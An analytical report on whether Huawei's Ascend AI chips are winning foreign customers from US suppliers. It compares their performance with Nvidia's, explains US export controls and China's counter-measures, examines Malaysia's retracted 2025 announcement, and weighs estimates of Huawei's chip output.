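# Are Huawei's Ascend chips winning foreign customers from US suppliers?

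## The chips, the US controls and the claim in dispute

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models. Huawei is a Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and its Ascend chips are China's main alternative to those of Nvidia and AMD, the US companies that lead most of the world market. Since 2025 some US officials, and Nvidia itself, have warned that Huawei will take foreign customers if the United States restricts its own chip exports. Others in Washington reply that Huawei can barely supply China. The dispute is partly about what will happen and partly about whether buyers outside China have already bought Ascend chips when they would otherwise have bought American ones.

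### The Ascend line

An accelerator's main parts are a silicon die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the die and supply it with data. The two most important figures for comparing accelerators are therefore how many operations they perform per second and how much data they can move in and out of memory per second. Training (building a model from data) needs a lot of both. Inference (running the finished model to answer requests) often depends more on the memory.

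Huawei launched the Ascend series in 2018, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025), and released its first flagship, the Ascend 910, in 2019. The 910 was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. On paper it was about as fast as Nvidia's A100, which came out a year later, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the 910 fell short in practice. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

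Huawei responded with the 910B, which first appeared in its documents in 2022. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes it on a 7-nanometre process, which TSMC moved beyond long ago. Huawei advertised the 910B as 25% faster than the 910, but CSET traced a quarter of that gain to a change in how Huawei counts operations. The 910B has 20 to 25 working cores, down from 30 to 32 in the 910, probably because of poor yields or a shortage of capacity at SMIC.

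The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, puts two dies in one package. A teardown cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, found foreign parts inside it: dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

The 950 line followed in 2026. Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies waste less silicon on a process with many defects. The line has two versions with different memory. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, seems to use slower, more plentiful memory in place of HBM. Huawei aims it at the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's request. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but less traffic to and from memory. The 950DT, scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, uses the same dies with faster memory and suits the second stage, when the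 model generates its answer. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027.

### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

The table gives speeds in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. A chip runs faster when it handles numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise, so only speeds at the same number of bits are comparable.

| Chip | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Figures from |
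|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.4 at 16-bit | 1.6 | CSET |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 at 16-bit, 2 at 8-bit | similar to the 950DT | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 at 4-bit | 8 | Epoch AI |

Huawei's newest chip therefore has about half the arithmetic speed of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth of the B300's. Epoch AI puts the lag at three to four years and expects it to last until at least 2030.

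Some comparisons are more favorable to Huawei. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, cites analysts who call the 950 series roughly comparable, by some measures, to the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. Comparing memory can support that view, as can comparing the 950's 4-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed. The view is harder to support when the chips' speeds are compared at the same precision.

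All of these are specifications. The most quoted figure for performance in use comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, cites DeepSeek's researchers as finding that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The figure is rough. McGuire's appendix applies it to the H200, and DeepSeek's finding was about inference, whereas McGuire uses it to make a point about training. But the 910C has about 80% of the H200's processing power on paper, so it trails by more in use than its specifications suggest.

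Software probably accounts for much of the shortfall. Developers write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software layer that demanding users have helped correct for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since opened CANN's code to outside developers and added hardware to the 950 that supports the programming style CUDA uses. As of September 2026, however, leading Chinese labs still trained their models mostly on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips to run them, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

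Huawei could still sell Ascend chips abroad despite these limits. A government that wants "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems run within the country and under its control, may only need to run an existing model, which is what Ascend chips do best. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for 8,192. Using more chips takes more power, adds parts that can fail and places heavier demands on the software.

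Huawei could also compete on price. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI noted that the 910B had about a third of the H100's performance at about a third of its price. Epoch AI assumes the newer 950DT costs around $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At that price, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The Straits Times has since reported that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing scarce components. If that increase is on top of the $20,000 and Nvidia's price does not change, the 950DT would offer less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

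### What US law restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs two relevant sets of controls, one aimed at Huawei and the other at the export of American chips.

The Entity List names foreign parties that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and US law lets BIS restrict what anyone may send them. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, so a company needs a licence to supply it with goods that fall under US export rules. A newer rule would extend such restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

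In 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped Taiwanese factories from making its chips. The listing alone had not done so. The rule subjects a chip made abroad to US export law if it was produced with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule shut Huawei out of nearly all of them. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly buys or uses a chip made in breach of US rules, including Huawei's customers, may also be in breach. That provision was the basis for a US warning about Ascend chips in May 2025.

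The US controls began in October 2022, when the United States barred sales to China of any chip as capable as the A100. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have limited access to American chips in much of the rest of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have again needed licences to send advanced AI chips to three groups of countries that US rules single out on security grounds, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would leak to China, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. Exporters now also need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever it is located.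 In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip ban by renting American chips in third countries.

The effects were quick. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have also reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver machines already on order, according to the paper. This resembles the situation described in the warnings about Huawei. In early December 2026 it was only weeks old, too recent for a buyer to have run a new tender, let alone installed anything.

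### The two positions

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeated the warning to Congress on 1 December 2026. He argues that a ban on sales to China leaves Chinese chipmakers a large market without American competitors, where they can earn money and improve their products before competing abroad. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him as saying on a 2025 earnings call that protecting them from US competition "only strengthens them abroad". If American companies are allowed to sell in China, he says, Chinese developers will keep depending on American technology. Huang accepts that national security must set some limits.

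David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a more direct version of the argument, about third countries. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips. Sacks shared reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the diffusion rule, as Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, recounts. The premise is that a country which cannot get enough American chips will turn to Huawei, and that Huawei will have chips to sell it. (The minister's office later withdrew the remarks about Huawei.)

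Nvidia has a large financial interest in this dispute. Huang has put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion, and in 2025 the company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge in a single quarter from controls on one chip, the H20. The argument may still be right, but Nvidia's interest is a reason to check it against evidence from other sources.

McGuire disputes the premise about supply. He argues that Huawei's chips are weaker, that the gap is widening, and that Huawei makes so few of them that China has every reason to keep them at home. Liang (2026) reported in August that the Ascend 910C had sold out in China, which supports McGuire's point about supply. McGuire also argues, contrary to Huang, that if the United States sells China large numbers of H200s, China can use those to meet its own needs and export Ascend chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also supported controls on chipmaking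 equipment, telling the Senate in June 2026 that they were crucial to the US lead.

McGuire's argument has two weaknesses. He found no evidence that any Chinese company owns a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips, but his search would miss a foreign government ministry or telecoms operator that bought its own Ascend system. Scarcity also does not determine where the chips go. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, and if Beijing wants a showcase abroad, it can send a few thousand chips there while companies at home wait. The shortage limits how much of the world market Huawei can take, but Huawei could still win a few prominent customers.

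The two sides are also partly talking about different years. McGuire could be right that Huawei cannot fill the gap now, and Huang could be right that a protected Huawei will be a stronger exporter in 2030. So far, only the claim about the present can be tested.

### What would count as winning a customer

News reports tend to treat any contact between Huawei and a foreign government as a win. It helps to grade the evidence, from weakest to strongest:

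1. A sales pitch. Huawei offers the chips, or a politician talks about them. This costs next to nothing and binds nobody.
2. A formal bid. Huawei or a partner answers a tender with a price and a quantity, which at least shows that it is willing to part with the chips.
3. A signed contract. The buyer has committed money, though deliveries can slip and governments can change their minds.
4. An installed system. The chips are running in the buyer's data centre, and someone other than the seller can confirm it.
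5. A repeat order. The buyer has lived with the chips and the software and wants more. For Ascend this is worth a lot, because the troubles with CANN only show up in use.

Even a repeat order does not prove that a US supplier lost a sale. The sale must also pass a second test, displacement, which means that the buyer would otherwise have bought US chips. A country that Washington would not supply under any likely policy fails this test because there was no American sale to lose. A buyer that adds a small Ascend system and still buys every Nvidia chip it had planned to buy also fails. A buyer that chose Huawei when it could have had Nvidia chips passes, but its choice is evidence about price or politics, not export controls. The case that would best support the warning is a buyer that wanted American chips and signed with Huawei after the licence was refused or long delayed.

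Huawei has made large gains in China, but sales there don't show whether it is winning foreign customers. Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50%, ABC News reports. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, now says that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). These figures are relevant to the first step of Huang's argument, the protected home market. But Washington limits what Nvidia may sell to Chinese buyers, and Beijing encourages them to buy domestic chips. A telecoms company in Brazil or a ministry in Egypt is choosing under different conditions.

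Chinese companies' own data centres abroad also make it harder to tell whether Huawei is winning foreign customers, because a customer in Malaysia may be a Chinese company that answers to Beijing. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that Beijing told Chinese technology companies to keep their Nvidia chips for overseas operations, while US regulators require that Nvidia chips sold to Chinese clients stay in China. What such a company installs abroad depends on these conflicting orders and says little about what Malaysians want to buy. The November 2026 rule makes the distinction more important. If a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data centre loses access to Nvidia chips and replaces them with Ascend chips, Huawei will have hardware running in Malaysia without having won a Malaysian customer.

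## May 2025: the US warning, China's reaction and Malaysia's retraction

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was ending the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with it. The same day, it warned companies everywhere that buying or using Ascend chips could break US law. Within eight days, China had threatened anyone who acted on the warning. In the same period, Malaysia made an announcement that David Sacks cited against the diffusion rule, then partly withdrew the announcement.

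Neither US step was a regulation. The warning about Ascend chips was guidance, meaning BIS's account of how existing law applies. As for the diffusion rule, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised to repeal it formally later. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the US Government Accountability Office decided a year later that BIS's announcement of this policy was itself a "rule", so the policy could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule only in November 2026.

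### How US law reaches a foreign buyer

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers chips that are fast enough to fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list and that come from companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The argument has five steps:

1. US law probably covers the chip through the foreign direct product rule, because American technology went into its design, its factory's equipment or both.
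2. Somebody probably needed a US licence. The designer has to send design files to the factory, and the factory has to send finished chips back. BIS says both transfers probably required a licence, even inside China. Huawei's involvement could require one too, because Huawei is on the Entity List.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, making the chip probably broke the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
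4. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) then applies to whoever handles the chip next. It forbids buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it.
5. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. By publishing the guidance, BIS gave buyers that awareness.

Before 13 May, a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur could have argued that it did not know how Huawei's design files reached a factory. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that a company may now be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, says BIS had mostly applied GP10 to companies that reported their own illegal exports. Those companies had to stop dealing with the goods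 until BIS gave them a waiver.

BIS had done something similar in 2022, although Hughes Hubbard, another law firm, calls the chip guidance the first of its kind. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US rules, so that anyone who serviced them was on notice. That list identified individual planes, whereas the chip guidance presumes a violation for every unit of a model, regardless of who made it or when. Freshfields compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence, except that the guidance went to a whole industry.

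A buyer can in theory rebut the presumption. BIS advises buyers to ask their supplier whether both the transfer of the designs and the transfer of the finished chips were authorised. This is not much help to an Ascend buyer, because Huawei is unlikely to have such authorisation, and a buyer who learns that it doesn't has more knowledge of the violation than before. BIS's ordinary licence exceptions do not apply either, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The buyer would need a separate waiver.

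The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It almost certainly covers the 950 line too, because BIS calls the list illustrative and applies the same reasoning to every Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. US rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The 910B scores about 6,400 (400 × 16) and the 950 chips about 8,000 (1,000 × 8), so the 950 chips qualify if the 910B does.

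The one exception is that BIS will not pursue someone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do. The wording refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit), so it would cover a laboratory teardown. It would probably not cover a telecoms company that ran a rack of Ascend servers for six months to see whether its customers liked them.

It is less clear how far the prohibition extends beyond the buyer. Lichtenbaum says BIS officials have told industry groups that most activities connected with these chips raise a GP10 problem, including supplying a part that someone else will put into an Ascend server and updating software that supports the chip. He finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that sells a power supply or a cable is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself.

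### The phrase "anywhere in the world"

The first press release was blunter than the guidance, stating without a "likely" or "may" that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. BIS soon replaced it, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted an updated release on 16 May. The new version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend chips.

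The change was smaller than it looked to some readers, who took it as a retreat. BIS addressed the guidance to people and companies "in the United States and abroad", so it covers the same places with or without the phrase. However, BIS presented every use of an Ascend chip as a violation in the first release, and in the guidance it presents use as a serious risk of one, which a buyer could avoid by producing the right licences. The guidance is closer to the law, since GP10 depends on what the buyer knows and on whether a violation took place.

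### What the guidance can do abroad

A foreign government can ignore the guidance more easily than a company can. US guidance does not change what is legal in Malaysia or Brazil, and Washington has no realistic way to fine a foreign ministry. But a ministry seldom builds a data centre without a contractor, a bank and suppliers for the rest of the equipment, and many of those companies depend on American technology or do business in the United States. BIS threatens violators with fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) says BIS has stressed that GP10 also covers banks that only support a transaction.

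Washington also has political leverage, because a government that wants Nvidia chips has reason to avoid annoying the officials who license them. In its November 2026 rule, for example, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Those threats concern American chips reaching Chinese companies, however, not a government's decision to buy from Huawei.

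There appears to be no public case of BIS punishing anyone for using an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum cited none in August 2025, and nothing since suggests there has been one. BIS may have had little to enforce, since there are so few known users outside China. The guidance could still have deterred buyers, which makes the warnings about Huawei harder to test. If hardly any foreign buyers turn up, it could be because Huawei had no chips to spare, because buyers didn't want them, or because buyers' lawyers and banks objected.

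The guidance still seems to be in force in December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists it as adopted. The November rule repealed the diffusion rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The first step of the guidance's argument depends on the foreign direct product rule.

### China's reply

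American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to reduce tariffs. The US issued its chip guidance two days later, and Beijing first responded by denouncing it. At a press conference on 15 May, China's Ministry of Commerce called the guidance "unilateral coercion" and said the US had no basis for its restrictions on Chinese chips (MOFCOM, 2025). Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) reports that the next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman used the phrase that stuck, "unilateral bullying".

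On 19 May, China's Commerce Ministry noted the softer press release but said the measure was as discriminatory as before, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). China also accused the Trump administration of undermining the Geneva talks, The Japan Times reported. The ministry had a point about the measure itself, since BIS had changed the release but not its legal argument.

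On 21 May the ministry added a warning that any organisation or individual that carried out the US measures, or helped to, could be breaking Chinese law. The English version in Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) mentions only "China's laws and regulations", but *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes the spokesperson as naming the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

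China passed that law in 2021. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that Article 12 forbids anyone to implement, or help implement, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. The injured party can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Rules issued in March 2025 also let officials summon offenders for interviews and order them to change their conduct.

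Neither the law nor the rules define "help implement". Geopolitechs asks whether the phrase would cover a company that postpones a purchase of Chinese chips or adds a clause about US rules to a supplier's contract. Even the compliance checks that BIS advises buyers to do might count.

A Singaporean bank with branches in Shanghai and New York could face legal trouble whether or not it lent to a customer who wanted to buy Ascend servers. Lending would finance the purchase, which GP10 forbids. If the bank refused and cited the guidance, Huawei could sue it in China over the lost sale. The safest course is probably to refuse on ordinary commercial grounds without mentioning the guidance, though a Chinese court might not believe that explanation. American courts would offer the bank little help. They have sometimes excused companies whose own governments compelled them to break US law, but Geopolitechs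 expects Washington to invoke national security, and judges usually defer to that.

China's threat is aimed at companies that would have dealt with Huawei if Washington had not told them to stop. It is unclear whether Chinese law would apply to a buyer that chose Nvidia because its chips are faster, and the law is much harder to enforce against a company with no business or assets in China.

In 2025 there was little sign that Beijing would follow through. Geopolitechs identified only one public case under Article 12. A European company had refused to pay a Chinese shipbuilder nearly 100 million yuan for an oil storage module after the US sanctioned the builder. The builder sued in China, and the European company eventually got a US licence and paid. The outcome is reassuring because the customer found a way to obey both governments, but it depended on Washington issuing the licence.

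The threat has since become more credible. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes two firsts in May 2026. China formally prohibited Chinese companies, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign ones, from complying with US sanctions on five refineries. It then used a new decree, Order 835, to forbid cooperation with an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Order 835 arguably also applies outside China. Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the US government warned American companies about six recent Chinese decrees, one of which punishes firms for obeying US sanctions. None of these actions concerned Ascend chips. A spokesperson issued the 2025 warning about the chips, and Beijing does not appear to have turned it into a formal order.

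### Malaysia's announcement

On 19 May, during this exchange, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure project in Kuala Lumpur. She said Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026, according to prepared remarks that Bloomberg saw and Taipei Times (2025) reported. A DeepSeek model would run on the system. Teo also said Malaysia no longer needed to rely on overseas clouds or data centres.

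The "national-scale" system said to be running seems to have been a single server. Developing Telecoms, a trade news site, reported from the speech that the first AI cloud ran on eight Ascend processors and belonged to Skyvast Cloud, a private Malaysian company. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cites reports that the cloud used the AlterMatic DT250, a server model that holds eight Ascend processors.

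The 3,000 units were part of a plan that Developing Telecoms attributes to Skyvast and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing company. It describes the units as processors spread over several sites, but other outlets, including Free Malaysia Today in *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025), took them to be servers. With eight processors each, 3,000 servers would have contained 24,000 Ascend chips.

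The budget suggests that "units" meant processors. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* says the consortium had put $100 million into cloud infrastructure and a "Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone" and set aside $60 million for processors, starting with 500 in 2025. If the $60 million was for all 3,000 units, each would cost $20,000, which is plausible for an accelerator but far too little for a server containing eight.

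On 20 May Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The next day the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry said the project was "not part of any official or national programme" and that the government had not developed, supported or managed it. The ministry promised to respect all applicable export control laws but asserted Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). It could thereby placate Washington without conceding that the US decides what Malaysia may buy.

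The timing suggests that the United States played a part in the retraction. BIS had published its guidance six days before the speech, and Developing Telecoms, citing Bloomberg, says the retraction came shortly after Sacks commented on the project. The trade ministry's promise about export controls also seems to be a response to Washington. However, there is no public evidence that the United States demanded the retraction, and Malaysian officials could have recognized the risk themselves from the news.

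The other explanation is that Teo got it wrong. Her speech presented a private company's project as a national one, and a single server is not a national system. But she was giving a prepared speech, so she did not simply misspeak. If she had only been wrong about the government's role, her office would have needed to correct that point, but it first withdrew her remarks about Huawei. Most likely, both explanations are partly right. Teo oversold a small private project, and the government corrected her within a day, starting with Huawei, because it feared the American reaction, whether or not US officials had contacted it.

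Even the eight processors may not have been sold. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, a report for the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, says in its subheading that there had been no sales of Ascend chips in Malaysia. Both accounts could be true if Huawei or a partner had lent the server for the launch. If Skyvast was running the server for customers, BIS's testing exception would be hard to apply, and Skyvast would have been at risk under GP10 even with one machine.

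The case is weak evidence that Huawei won a customer. It rests on a politician's speech, a company's plan and perhaps one installed server, which nobody independent seems to have confirmed. Nothing suggests that Skyvast had tried to buy Nvidia chips first, so there is no sign that a US supplier lost a sale. Little has emerged about the project since May 2025, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation that Skyvast received the 500 processors it planned for 2025 or any of the rest of the 3,000.

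## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

The 3,000 processors in the Malaysian plan would have been 1.5% of Huawei's 2025 output on the lowest public estimate and less than 0.4% on the highest. Nobody outside Huawei sees the production figures. Some estimates are of dies and others are of finished chips, and a 910C contains two dies.

### From wafer to finished chip

Most Ascend chips now start as silicon wafers at SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a packaged Ascend processor takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would therefore become a chip in January 2027. Two new factories dedicated to Huawei were due to open late in 2026, too late to add to that year's output.

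SMIC has more capacity than Huawei uses for Ascend chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The study estimated that a single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share because its yields were poor, which made phone chips, which are much smaller, a better business.

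Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get bigger. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The same formula gives about 18% for a 910C die and 35% for the smaller 950 die, though neither is a measured yield.

Huawei also had a stock of TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues say it obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a company called Sophgo for roughly $500 million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months.

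Packaging then joins the dies to each other and to the memory. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, cites people familiar with the matter who partly blamed the 910C shortage on the difficulty of this step. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight stacks of HBM.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part of an Ascend chip. On 2 December 2024 the US announced controls on HBM sales to China, and it required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline, by Patel and colleagues' count, and China ended up with 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million chips. CXMT, China's main memory maker, was only starting to produce HBM.

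When high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short, Huawei can't make more chips just by getting more dies. Each 910C needs two dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose Huawei has 4 million working dies and 2 million stacks. It has enough dies for 2 million 910Cs but enough memory for only 250,000, which leaves 3.5 million dies unused. If SMIC doubled its output, Huawei would only have more unused dies. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026. They estimated that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese memory alone, but could make more than 5 million with enough HBM.

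Huawei partly got around this with the 950PR, which seems not to use HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei's Chinese customers still ordered the chip in large numbers.

### The estimates

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. Later estimates were mostly higher.

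| Date | Source | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler, cited by McGuire | At most 200,000 chips | None given | US government assessment |
| Early September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs | 250,000–300,000 910Cs on Chinese HBM alone | Model of die and HBM supplies |
| Late September 2025 | Gulf News | Up to 1 million dies, including those for about 300,000 910Cs | Up to 1.6 million dies, including those for 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's plans, from unnamed people |
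| December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 chips (high case 800,000) | 1 million chips (high case 2 million) | Assumptions based on public estimates |
| Spring 2026 | Tom's Hardware | None given | 750,000 950PRs | Huawei's reported target |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Model of each source of memory |

Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips was probably too low. Huawei's AI chip revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. That would be $37,500 per chip, close to the price of an Nvidia B300. Huawei is unlikely to have charged that much for a 910C, though the revenue may include servers and other equipment.

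The 1.6 million dies in the Gulf News report correspond to 700,000 chips, because Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 chips of a newer design with four. The total includes dies that Huawei already had in stock and depends on its own forecasts of yield, so it isn't a forecast of what SMIC would make in 2026.

The estimates for 2025 differ even when counted in dies. Patel and colleagues' 805,000 chips would contain about 1.46 million dies, counting one for each 910B and two for each 910C, while Bloomberg's sources put the maximum at one million.

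McGuire seems to have confused two of these numbers. He says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for that year and gave a range like McGuire's only for 2026. As a result, he treats 800,000 chips in 2025 as an extreme case, twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number as its central estimate three months earlier.

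The mistake does not change his conclusion. He assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will make 50% more each year. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In his middle case, the figure is about 1% by 2027.

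Epoch AI gets a similar result by adding up Huawei's memory supplies. Its estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

Half of that total matches Huawei's own reported target, so it is not independent evidence that Huawei met the target. The smuggling figures are even weaker evidence, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

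As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public figure for how many Ascend chips Huawei has made this year. The best clue is its revenue forecast. In the spring, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips for the year, based on orders it already had, the Financial Times reported. That would be $8,000 per chip if it made 1.5 million, compared with about $9,400 in 2025 if it made 800,000 that year. A fall would be odd in a year when Huawei raised prices, though the 950PR may well be cheaper than the 910C. The lower figure could mean that 1.5 million is too high, or that revenue will exceed the forecast, which the newspaper's sources thought possible if production went well.

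### Demand inside China

Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it cannot make enough Ascend chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Eric Xu, the rotating chairman, says Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but he also said that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even there, ServerNews reports.

Outselling Nvidia in China is no longer hard. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the market there fell to zero, and the small batches of H200s it has since shipped brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's earlier sales in China are a more useful comparison. They came to $17.1 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to the Financial Times, so Huawei's expected $12 billion would not replace them, and Chinese demand has grown since.

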